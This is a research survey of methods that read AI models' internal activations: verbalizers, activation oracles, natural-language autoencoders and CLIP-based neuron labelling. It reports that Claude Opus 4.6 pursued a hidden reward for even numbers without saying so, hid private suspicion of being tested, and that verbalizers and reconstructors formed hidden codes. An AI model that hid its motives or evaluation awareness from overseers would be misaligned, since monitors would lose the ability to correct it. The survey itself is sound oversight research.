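*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) repeats a test from earlier papers on verbalizers. Each question asks for one fact about something in the input, such as a country's currency or a star's constellation. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in its first 20 tokens.

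The experiment compared three ways of answering questions, all using Llama 3.1 8B. In the first, a verbalizer trained on Pan and colleagues' questions received the target model's activations. In the second, an ordinary copy of the model received the input text instead. In the third, another copy, trained on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations, rebuilt the input text, and the ordinary copy answered from that version.

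| Question | Verbalizer with activations | Ordinary copy with the text | Ordinary copy with rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Dish's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

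On a second model, Ministral 8B, the ordinary copy with the text averaged 0.68 and the verbalizer 0.61. Patchscopes, the method that needs no training, averaged 0.38 on Llama and 0.27 on Ministral.

The comparison with the original text tests whether the questions require activations. If a model can answer them from the text alone, a good score can't show that a verbalizer supplies privileged information. The rebuilt text shows that the activations contain enough of the input for a verbalizer to succeed by recovering it, but this doesn't prove that verbalizers work this way.

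The questions about athletes hint that descriptions report more than what the model read, because the verbalizer did significantly better on both than an ordinary model given rebuilt text. Li and colleagues point out that the ordinary model is wordy and may use up its 20 tokens before it gets to the answer. But a copy they fine-tuned on Pan and colleagues' questions, which should have made it brief, named the right sport from rebuilt text only 39 percent of the time. They write that rebuilt text always gives better results when the verbalizer is also limited to one layer, but their own figures for athletes contradict this.

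One way to separate the two models' knowledge would be to use a verbalizer from a different model family. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, but its accuracy was between 0 and 20 percent on every question, too low for a useful comparison.

### People who don't exist

Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the target model on biographies and interviews of invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. They then ran prompts about these people through the target model and asked a verbalizer that had not been trained on the biographies for the facts. The results below are for country of origin in each of the three versions of the dataset.

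| Facts about the people | Ordinary copy with the text | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match their names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled between people | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Entirely made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the version where the facts match the names, a person with a Brazilian-sounding name probably comes from Brazil, so a verbalizer could score 0.72 by recovering the name and guessing.

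Shuffling the facts removes that clue. If the target model has learned that the person with the Brazilian-sounding name comes from Japan, the verbalizer can find that out only from the activations. Its accuracy fell to 0.03 on the shuffled facts. Its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so it was mostly writing what the names suggested.

In the made-up version, both the people and the answers are invented. Every method scored zero on every fact, although Li and colleagues confirmed that the target model had learned these facts. The zero is slightly weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because the verbalizer would have had to write names of countries and foods that it had never encountered.

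They then tested the reverse case, where the verbalizer had been trained on facts the target model lacked. These facts were about made-up people, and the activations came from an ordinary Llama that had never been trained on them. A faithful verbalizer should therefore have got nothing right, but this one was right 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the fact. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct ones were probably lucky guesses. Even so, the verbalizer could only have learned the possible answers from its own training.

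The verbalizer's average accuracy over the six facts was 0.27, and 0.24 when the target model had also learned about the made-up people. Whether the target model knew the facts apparently made no difference to how well the verbalizer "read" them.

### An oracle that did better

Karvonen and colleagues ran the shuffled test on their oracles and got a more encouraging result. The original dataset was not public, so they made their own with 100 people. The prompt contained only "My name is" and a name. On three open models, the oracle gave the right fact about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for a copy of the model that was not trained to read activations. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, accuracy reached 35 percent, though less varied training worked about as well.

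They trained each oracle on activations from the original model, then applied it unchanged to the copy that had learned the facts. The oracle couldn't have known the facts from its own training, they weren't in the prompt, and the names gave no clue. The same reasoning applies to the secret words in the Taboo models. Part of the gain might come from better guessing, since a trained oracle gives short, plausible answers. But the oracles also clearly beat Patchscopes when they had to choose between two answers, where good guessing helps much less.

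The answers do seem to contain some privileged information, though not much. It is hard to say why Li and colleagues found almost none. They trained their verbalizer only on Pan and colleagues' questions, while Karvonen and colleagues also trained their oracles on classification and on predicting nearby text. Karvonen and colleagues also inserted the activations differently, took them from halfway through the network instead of averaging results over the first 15 layers, and used models of up to 70 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test a verbalizer with more knowledge than its target, so their results don't rule out an oracle using its own knowledge.

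A low score may also result partly from the target model. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80 percent of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance when Karvonen and colleagues asked about the same facts in yes-or-no questions. Knowledge this inconsistent may not appear in the activations for a name at all. In Li and colleagues' work, even a probe trained specifically to find such facts was right only about a quarter of the time.

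### Oracles on safety tasks

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the public oracles for Qwen3 models often gave answers too vague to prove wrong when researchers tried them on tasks unlike their training. When the researchers pushed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up. The paper attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, in which an oracle paraphrases the words near an activation. It can do this because most of its training consists of predicting those words. An earlier account of the work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026), adds that the oracles showed some signal on tasks close to their training, and that their performance was very difficult to evaluate.

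Part of the poor performance came from how the answers were scored. Bauer and colleagues noticed that oracles for Qwen models tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test of whether a chain of thought was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or gave in to the user, the original oracle was right 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing. This bias towards "No" hid useful information that the oracle had extracted. When the researchers measured how strongly the oracle favoured "Yes" in each case, it favoured "Yes" more for a random sycophantic example than for a random honest one 83 percent of the time. This figure is called the AUC, and guessing would again give 50 percent.

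Bauer and colleagues also found that activations were more useful than the text for explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored modestly with 50 activations, but still higher than the target model did with the full text, a comparison the earlier tests lacked. Their new training recipe raised the score for avoiding made-up details from 69 to 85 percent, but they say the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

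### False claims in autoencoder descriptions

An autoencoder works without a question, but its verbalizer is also a full language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the whole input would probably do well on all their tests of how informative the descriptions are. So the tests can show that an autoencoder improves during training, but not that it reveals anything the text doesn't.

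The researchers could check directly whether the descriptions were right about the input. They ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out each claim about the text and judge whether it was true. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly the same during training.

Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, the descriptions correctly gave the theme as records of the Joseon dynasty. They also cited a work, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the text didn't mention. Like this citation, most false claims were related to the text.

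The researchers produced descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim from the final token's description appeared in the others. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. In practice, the researchers read the descriptions for themes and give a specific claim more weight if it recurs.

They also tried using the reconstructor to detect false claims. If a claim is unrelated to the activation, deleting it should barely worsen the reconstruction. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. All of these findings concern claims about the input. Nobody can check claims about the model's internal state, such as "the model suspects a trick", against the text, and those claims may have a different error rate.

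On open models, the problem appears to grow with training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three such models and had another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compare each claim with the source. As the reconstructions improved, the descriptions contained more useful information, but the share of claims that the source contradicted or didn't support also rose. That share was 78 to 84 percent in their finished autoencoders and 76 to 93 percent in four autoencoders that Anthropic had released.

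One source says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description of the activation instead gives the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. It has the correct theme, a person's real name, but the verbalizer evidently had to supply the names itself.

These percentages count a claim as "unsupported" if the source doesn't state or imply it, so a correct statement about what the model was going to write next could count against the autoencoder. The flat rate for Claude and the rising one for the open models are also hard to compare, because they come from different models, judges and definitions. Even with these caveats, a reader who takes a detail from one of these descriptions at face value will often be wrong.

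### Editing a description to change the behaviour

A reconstructor lets researchers intervene on the target model by editing a description and turning it back into numbers. They can then see whether the model behaves as they would expect from the edited text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a rhyme in which Claude Opus 4.6 followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. By itself this is weak evidence that the model had planned its rhyme, because someone who had read only the first line might guess "rabbit" too.

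The researchers replaced everything in the description that belonged to the rabbit rhyme: "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor then produced one activation from the edited text and one from the original. If Δ is the difference between these two and h is the model's real activation at the line break, they changed h to

h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖.

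The number α sets the size of the push relative to h. With α = 0.5, the added part is half as long as h. At α = 0.5 and above, the model no longer wrote "rabbit". The edit succeeded about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" roughly equally common. Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

A stricter version of the test failed. The researchers replaced the activation with one rebuilt from the edited description, rather than just adjusting it, and Opus 4.6 behaved as before. Perhaps the plan is spread over several positions, matters more at another layer, or was lost in the reconstruction. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the replacement consistently produced "mouse", using an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the plan. The description of Opus 4.6's activation was therefore on the right subject, but that activation was probably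 not the main place where the model stored its planned rhyme.

In another experiment, the prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. The researchers changed the wording so that even numbers brought a penalty, and applied the resulting push only at the token that closed the code. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random push.

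The edit about penalties is better evidence than the rhyme because it contained no instruction to choose an odd number, whereas putting "mouse" into a description might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". But small changes to the prompt alter the original behaviour, and the researchers found that it doesn't seem to occur at all through the model's public interface.

They also used a separate method to check a description of arithmetic. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, showed the same thing. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the question, and they outweighed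 the tool's result. Because of the graph, the researchers could say with some confidence that the description reported something the model had computed.

### Identifying a state or explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that an autoencoder's training never tests the part of a description that would make it an explanation. Suppose the loan activation is described as "an extremely old applicant, whom the model will refuse because of her age". The words about an old applicant identify the activation for the reconstructor to rebuild, while the words about the refusal characterise it by stating what it does.

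If the reconstructor needs only the identifying words, the verbalizer can write anything about the refusal without losing reward. If the words about the refusal do affect the reconstruction, they are rewarded for bringing it closer to the activation, whether or not they are true. A false but closely related account can therefore score as well as a true one. Šekrst and Geld think the deletion experiment is consistent with this. False claims related to the text affected the reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reward depends on closeness rather than truth.

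Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions changed what the model did, which looks like a counterexample. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word leads the reconstructor to a different activation, which shows only that the word picks out a state. The researchers learned what the state does from the model's answers, not from the reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld also suggest a weaker reading of the experiment, in which the push carries the content of the edit into the model, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers bring a penalty. It would then be unclear whether the original state was a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards even numbers.

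They are right about the score. But their argument doesn't undermine the interventions, because an intervention can fail, as the swap on Opus 4.6 did. A successful intervention supports the fairly modest claim that the activation affects the choice in roughly the direction the words suggest. That would be enough for the loan applicant, whatever one calls the state. If changing "extremely old" to "37 years old" in the description turned the refusal into an approval, she would know what to correct on the form.

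The argument is stronger when nobody can say what behaviour a description predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. They took descriptions at 50 random positions in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description indicated this suspicion. They flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. The share of transcripts flagged fell, or at least didn't rise, when they rewrote the test questions to look more like real use.

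This shows that the activations differ in some way between tests and ordinary use. But Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial-looking prompts or the format of a benchmark would produce the same pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other means. That is good advice when the description is of a rhyme or a sum, but there may be no other way to confirm a suspicion that the model never expresses.

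Šekrst and Geld propose that developers report the identifying and characterising parts of a description separately, include the rate of false claims about the input, and mark every characterisation as unverified until it passes a test like the one with the rhyme. If editing a clause doesn't change the reconstruction, the score provides no support for that clause. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference and compare the result with what the clause predicts.

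### How much a good reconstruction proves

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how far a reconstruction depends on individual claims. He used a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B and a score that corrects for chance:

r = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀).

Here c is the cosine similarity between an activation and its reconstruction, and c₀ is the average similarity between mismatched activations and reconstructions. If c were 0.92 and c₀ were 0.5, r would be 0.42/0.5 = 0.84, the autoencoder's actual score. Dingeto then changed one claim at a time to a false alternative and computed the score again. For example, "born in 1899" might become "born in 1962".

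Changing a specific claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 2 percent of the 1,517 claims tested. The true share is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. But the reconstruction survived paraphrasing and collapsed when the content words were masked, so it clearly depended mostly on the general subject. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as accurately as the general subject, so many of the details probably weren't there for the verbalizer to find.

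Dingeto found a different fault in small artificial models, where he knew exactly what each activation contained. He generated stories and marketplace scenes from templates with blanks for details such as an object, and trained autoencoders on them in the usual way. In all five runs, the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed private codes. The verbalizer would write a false detail, and the reconstructor had learned which true detail it stood for. For example, the word "mirror" in a description might reliably mean that the story contained a lamp.

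To confirm this, he trained a second reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output. For details that carried a code, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims still affected the reconstruction, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden messages in their own descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes barely worsened the reconstructions, which is good evidence against a code in the wording but weaker evidence against codes like Dingeto's, because a French translation of "mirror" still refers to a mirror. No one knows whether such codes occur in large autoencoders.

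### Two proposed remedies

Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that others can read it. His method, RECAP, attaches simple predictors to one of the model's layers. During training, the predictors have to work out chosen facts from the activations, and the model adjusts to make this possible. The quantity that training reduces is

L = L_text + w · L_facts,

where L_text is the usual error in predicting text, L_facts is the predictors' error, and w sets how much the facts matter. In the artificial models, this left text prediction almost unchanged. Autoencoders trained on them afterwards described the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, and the codes disappeared.

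On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the verbalizer's statements about which words had occurred in the text were true 44 percent of the time with RECAP and 6 percent without it, so most were false even with RECAP. A newly trained probe was much better than the verbalizer at identifying what the activation contained. Given a true and a false statement by the verbalizer, the probe ranked the true one higher 96 percent of the time with RECAP and 82 percent without it. When Dingeto chose false edits specifically to keep the reconstruction score high, the probe still ranked the true statement higher 95 percent of the time with RECAP, but only 51 percent without it, about the same as guessing.

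The bank would have to choose the facts before training its model, and the method can't help with facts nobody thought of. The method also shows only what an activation stores. In Dingeto's experiments, replacing the activations barely changed what the model did. A probe could therefore confirm that the loan model had stored the year 1899 without showing that the year led to the refusal.

Lek and colleagues changed the autoencoder's reward instead. The usual reward has a blind spot, which they illustrate with an activation that can point right, left, up or down with equal probability. A description that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, so it is informative. But the reconstructor has to commit to one answer. If it chooses right, its squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, an average of 2. Without the description, the four possible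 errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, and the average is also 2. In general, when activations and reconstructions have length 1, the lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Right and left cancel out, so μ is zero and "horizontal" earns nothing.

Their version, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the description and a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. Suppose the activation points right, but the noisy copy points halfway between right and up. The description "horizontal" now lets the reconstructor rule out up and move its estimate to the right, which reduces the error. The verbalizer's reward depends on the total error across many noise levels, from almost no noise to almost pure noise.

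The table compares the two kinds of training. Unsupported claims include those the source contradicts. Accuracy is how often another language model correctly classified the source text from the description alone.

| Target model | Unsupported claims, usual reward | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, usual reward | Accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
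| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The descriptions became more reliable and stayed about as informative, which suggests that much of the confabulation wasn't needed for a good reconstruction. But most claims still had no support in the source. The new reward doesn't directly favour true statements, and Lek and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee faithfulness to the model's mechanisms.

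Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoders in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and used other methods to confirm what the descriptions suggested. They plan to add checks to future audits for whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so.

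## How can a description of an internal state be retrieved instead of written?

A verbalizer composes its own text, so it can make up names and dates. A search program can instead compare the internal state with a list of phrases and return the closest ones. It can't return a name that isn't on the list, but it can still return a phrase that doesn't fit the state.

The comparison requires the state and the phrases to be in the same embedding space. For images, researchers usually use CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network embeds images and the other embeds text. Training on captioned images moved each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions, so the embedding of a zebra photograph ends up near that of the words "a zebra".

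If the target model is CLIP, researchers can compare parts of its internal state directly with phrases. For other image models, they find images that strongly activate one part of the model, then use CLIP to match those images with phrases. The phrases describe the images, so they describe that part of the model only indirectly.

### Ranking three phrases

Suppose the state is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the list contains three phrases. All the embeddings have length 1, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

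| Phrase | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| striped animal | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 |
| red text | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 + 0 + 0 = 0.80 |
| forest | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36 |

The program returns "striped animal". Without that phrase in the list, it returns "red text" with a score of 0.80, and nothing in its output shows that a better phrase is missing. With "red text" also removed, it returns "forest".

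A partial remedy is to accept a phrase only if it scores higher than an empty text. If the empty text has the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8), it scores 0.48. The program then rejects "forest" and returns no label, but it still accepts "red text".

### Labelling parts of an image model

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels single neurons. A neuron here is one number in a layer's activation, averaged over the whole image. The method runs thousands of images through the target model and records how strongly each one activates the neuron. CLIP then scores the same images against the 20,000 most common English words, and the neuron gets the word whose scores best match its activations.

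Cosine similarity is a poor way to compare these two lists of numbers, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one known class, such as "sea lion". With the 1,000 class names as the list, cosine similarity picked the right name for 15.9 percent of the neurons. Their preferred score picked it for 95 percent. In its basic form, the score for a phrase t is

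score(t) = ln P(t | B) − λ ln P(t),

where B is the set of images that activate the neuron most, P(t | B) is the probability, according to CLIP, that t fits all of them, and P(t) is the average of that probability over all the neurons in the layer. The second term penalises words that fit everything. Let λ be 1, and suppose "photograph" has a probability of 0.9 for this neuron and 0.9 on average, while "zebra" has 0.5 and 0.01. "Photograph" scores ln(0.9/0.9) = 0 and "zebra" scores ln(0.5/0.01) = 3.9. The preferred version uses 100 images and gives slightly less weight to those that activate the neuron less.

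*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) labels CLIP's attention heads, which gather information from selected parts of the image. Each head adds a list of numbers to the sum that makes up CLIP's image embedding. This embedding lies in a space shared by images and text, so each head's contribution does too.

The TextSpan algorithm searches for the phrases that best account for how a head's output varies between images. It takes the product of each phrase's embedding with the head's output for every image and picks the phrase for which this product varies most. It then removes that phrase's direction from all the outputs and phrase embeddings, and repeats. The first phrases for one head were "a semicircular arch", "an isosceles triangle" and "an oval", so this head seems to deal with shapes.

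Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, describe the whole embedding of one image as a mixture of phrases. Their list has 15,000 common phrases of one or two words. If z is the image's embedding and cᵢ the embedding of phrase i, they choose weights wᵢ, none of them negative, to minimise

‖Σ wᵢcᵢ − z‖² + 2λ Σ wᵢ.

The first term is the error of the mixture. The second makes most weights zero, usually leaving 5 to 20 phrases. In the example above, 0.75 times "striped animal" plus 0.35 times "red text" gives exactly (0.8, 0.6, 0). The image might show a zebra beside a red sign, a combination that the single best phrase would not show. Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of CLIP's space, so Bhalla and colleagues first subtract the average image embedding from the images and the average phrase embedding from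 the phrases.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, return to single neurons. They take about 30 images that strongly activate a neuron, crop them to the parts that mattered, and average their embeddings from a model like CLIP. They then rank phrases by cosine similarity to this average, minus the similarity of an empty text. If no phrase is more similar than the empty text, the neuron gets no label. Unlike the other three methods, SemanticLens also computes attribution scores for how much each neuron contributed to a particular prediction. Without such scores, a label describes what a neuron responds to in general but doesn't explain any one decision.

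### Concepts of several words in a language model

Some tools for language models, such as the Jacobian lens, already rank words. The lens multiplies an activation h by a matrix J, which holds the average effect of small changes in h on the model's last layer. But many concepts take more than one token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To complete it with "event horizon", the model should first represent the concept of a black hole, but the lens can show only "black", which it ranks eighth.

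Concept Lens builds its list of phrases as it runs. It takes high-ranking tokens from the lens as possible first tokens, and the target model completes each one using the original sentence as context. For example, the model might complete "Black" as "black hole" or "black market".

To get a vector for each candidate, the method places it in a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The activations at selected positions in the sentence about Paris still hold a trace of the concept. If hₜ(C) is the activation at position t with candidate C, and μₜ is the usual activation there, the vector is

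v_C = Σ αₜ (hₜ(C) − μₜ),

where the weights αₜ add up to 1. Apart from some rescaling, the candidate's score is cos(Jv_C, Jh). Single tokens compete in the same ranking.

Gong and colleagues checked these vectors with 500 words that are normally single tokens. They split each word into two pieces, such as "air" and "port", and computed a vector from the pieces. In 98.0 to 99.8 percent of cases, depending on the model, this vector was closer to the lens's own direction for the original word than to its direction for any other word.

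They then tested the whole method on five models, using 2,400 sentences that each require a concept they don't name. A sentence counted as a success if the right concept ranked in the top ten at any one of several middle layers. The success rate was 36.6 percent with the Jacobian lens and 54.5 percent with R-lens, a variant that works better on early layers. Template Lens, which searches a fixed list, reached 21.7 percent. A random ranking succeeded less than 0.1 percent of the time under the same rule.

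### When the right phrase is missing

Template Lens's list of 38,400 concepts contained only 25.7 percent of the right answers. Concept Lens also fails mostly because its candidates don't include the right phrase. It ranked the right concept in the top ten for 23.1 to 61.9 percent of sentences, depending on the model and the lens. When Gong and colleagues added the right concept to the candidates, that range rose to 80.2–98.8 percent.

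CLIP-Dissect depends on its list in the same way. Oikarinen and Weng found that the average similarity between its labels and the true class names was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000 words, and 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names.

Combining terms can make up for some gaps in the vocabulary. SpLiCE described curly-coated retrievers as a combination of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which is quite accurate. But it did poorly on many animal species that are hard to describe in one or two words, such as the red-breasted merganser, until Bhalla and colleagues added the class names.

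A gap in the list could be serious for the loan applicant. Suppose the bank's list has phrases about debts, income and employment but none about age. The search might then return "high debts" for an activation that mainly represents an extremely old applicant. She might well have high debts, so the phrase would seem plausible to her, and she would have no way to know that the list had no phrases about age.

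Crowdsourced raters scored how well CLIP-Dissect's labels matched the images that activated each neuron, and the average was 3.57 out of 5. As a baseline, they also rated labels drawn at random from the list, which averaged 2.61. The lowest possible rating is 1, so the random labels scored over 60 percent as far above the minimum as CLIP-Dissect's labels did. A rater's approval of a single label is therefore weak evidence that the label is correct.

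Replacing the phrase embeddings with random vectors gives a similar baseline for mixtures. Bhalla and colleagues found that SpLiCE's phrases often reconstructed the image embedding no better than random vectors did, although classification from the mixtures was much more accurate with real phrases. They suggest, perhaps rightly, that CLIP's embeddings also contain a lot of information unrelated to meaning. The result also means that a close reconstruction doesn't show that the phrases are right.

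TextSpan did better on this test. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the output of each head in CLIP's last four attention layers with the part that the head's phrases could express, and replaced everything else with averages. With 60 phrases per head, CLIP still classified 72.77 percent of images correctly, compared with 75.25 percent normally. The 3,498 sentences they got from ChatGPT worked better than common English words or random vectors at every list length they tried. But they had asked ChatGPT for extra sentences about patterns they had already noticed, such as colours, so the sentences partly reflect what they expected to find.

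Even a long list can't help when no simple phrase fits. CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron "music" although neither human annotators nor another labelling program could find a clear theme in it. Oikarinen and Weng therefore suggest a minimum score, which they set using their own ratings of 500 labels. This minimum would leave about 30 percent of the neurons in one model and 22 percent in another without a label.

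Leaving a neuron unlabelled can be informative. Among the neurons that mattered for recognising an ox, SemanticLens left several without a label because no phrase matched them better than the empty text. When Dreyer and colleagues looked at the images that activated these neurons, they found Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which tend to appear in the training photographs of oxen. If every neuron had to be given a label, these might have been given phrases about animals, which would have hidden what they respond to.

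### When the similarity belongs to another model

CLIP-Dissect gave the label "zebra" to a neuron that probably just detects stripes, and "underwater" to one that probably detects blue. CLIP places striped things near zebras whether or not the target model does. CLIP-Dissect also failed to identify a neuron that responds to white backgrounds, because it handles image backgrounds poorly.

Conversely, CLIP can treat two things as similar when the target model distinguishes them. Dreyer and colleagues point out that zebra stripes and the stripes of a striped boarfish are close in meaning, but a model that has to tell the two animals apart may use them very differently.

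How well a label fits a neuron also depends on which images are checked. Oikarinen and Weng ranked images by how strongly they activated a neuron. The labels fitted the top 0.1 percent quite well, but images from the top 1 and 5 percent often showed things only slightly related to the label.

Still, CLIP's measure of similarity can agree surprisingly well with the target model's. Using images that included no dogs, CLIP-Dissect gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 neurons that each represent a dog breed. It also identified neurons for two species of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. For specialised subjects, a specialised embedding model is the sensible choice, such as the version of CLIP trained on skin lesions that Dreyer and colleagues used.

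Concept Lens avoids this problem because it computes the candidates' vectors with the target model itself. It could still rank phrases highly just because they sound likely, so Gong and colleagues tested it on pairs of sentences that ask for the same kind of fact about different concepts. They swapped the two sentences' activations and kept the candidates and their vectors fixed. Depending on the model, the right concept was among the top ten candidates 61.0 to 88.2 percent of the time with the sentence's own activation, but only 1.0 to 10.9 percent of the time with the other sentence's activation.

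The ranking clearly depends on the activation, but even with the right activation, the right concept came first only 5.1 to 13.3 percent of the time. Some of the phrases ranked above it may be near-synonyms.

The swap also doesn't show that the activation provides information that the sentence doesn't, since a reader could work out the concept from the sentence. For comparison, Gong and colleagues ranked the same candidates by how likely the model was to write them after a prompt containing the sentence, which requires no access to activations. This text-only ranking put the right concept in the top ten 70.6 to 88.1 percent of the time, compared with 85.1 to 98.3 percent for Concept Lens with R-lens.

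On the largest model, Concept Lens scored 90.0 percent against 88.1 percent for the text-only ranking, and it had the advantage of counting its best layer. On Qwen3-14B, the text-only ranking put the right concept first in 32.7 percent of cases, compared with 20.1 percent for Concept Lens. Reading the activation therefore often adds little to reading the text for these sentences.

### When the model doesn't use what the phrase describes

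In another of Gong and colleagues' examples, a model answers "Noor is the youngest" to two versions of a puzzle, one consistent and one with a contradiction. For the contradictory version, Concept Lens returns "contradiction between the statements", which a reader couldn't tell from the model's answer. This is useful to know, but it doesn't explain the answer, which was the same without the contradiction. Barez and colleagues likewise advise researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

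Removing a component can show whether the model uses it. Gandelsman and colleagues tried this with pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. CLIP tends to misclassify water birds on land and land birds on water. To remove the heads whose phrases were about places, they replaced each head's contribution with its average. They then measured accuracy on the group of pictures where CLIP did worst. For comparison, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result.

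| Heads removed | CLIP ViT-B-16 | CLIP ViT-L-14 | CLIP ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Heads about places | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The labels evidently identified heads that mattered, though removing random heads also produced a fair part of the gain on the first two versions. The experiment covers only what each head adds directly to the final embedding, but a head can also influence the answer through later layers.

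Bhalla and colleagues instead removed words from SpLiCE's mixtures. When they set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero, accuracy at recognising whether a person wore glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy at recognising gender barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.96. So those words carry information about glasses in the mixture. But the classifier used an embedding rebuilt from the mixture, so the result is weaker evidence about how CLIP's original embedding leads to an answer.

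Removing correctly labelled neurons also may not stop a model from using the feature they describe. Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens on a model that detects melanoma (a skin cancer) and found neurons for red skin, plasters and rulers, which shouldn't affect a diagnosis. Attribution scores showed that the model relied on these neurons. The researchers removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output, but adding a red tint to images without melanoma still lowered accuracy by more than 20 percent. Presumably other neurons without those labels carried the same information. Retraining the model on images with such artefacts pasted in worked much better.

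Researchers can test a suspicion raised by the labels by changing the input, without altering the network. For the ox classifier, Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures that showed an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart, but no ox. When a picture showed only one of these, the model's score for "ox" was nearly always lower than for pictures of real oxen. When a picture showed all three, "ox" was among the model's top five guesses more than half the time.

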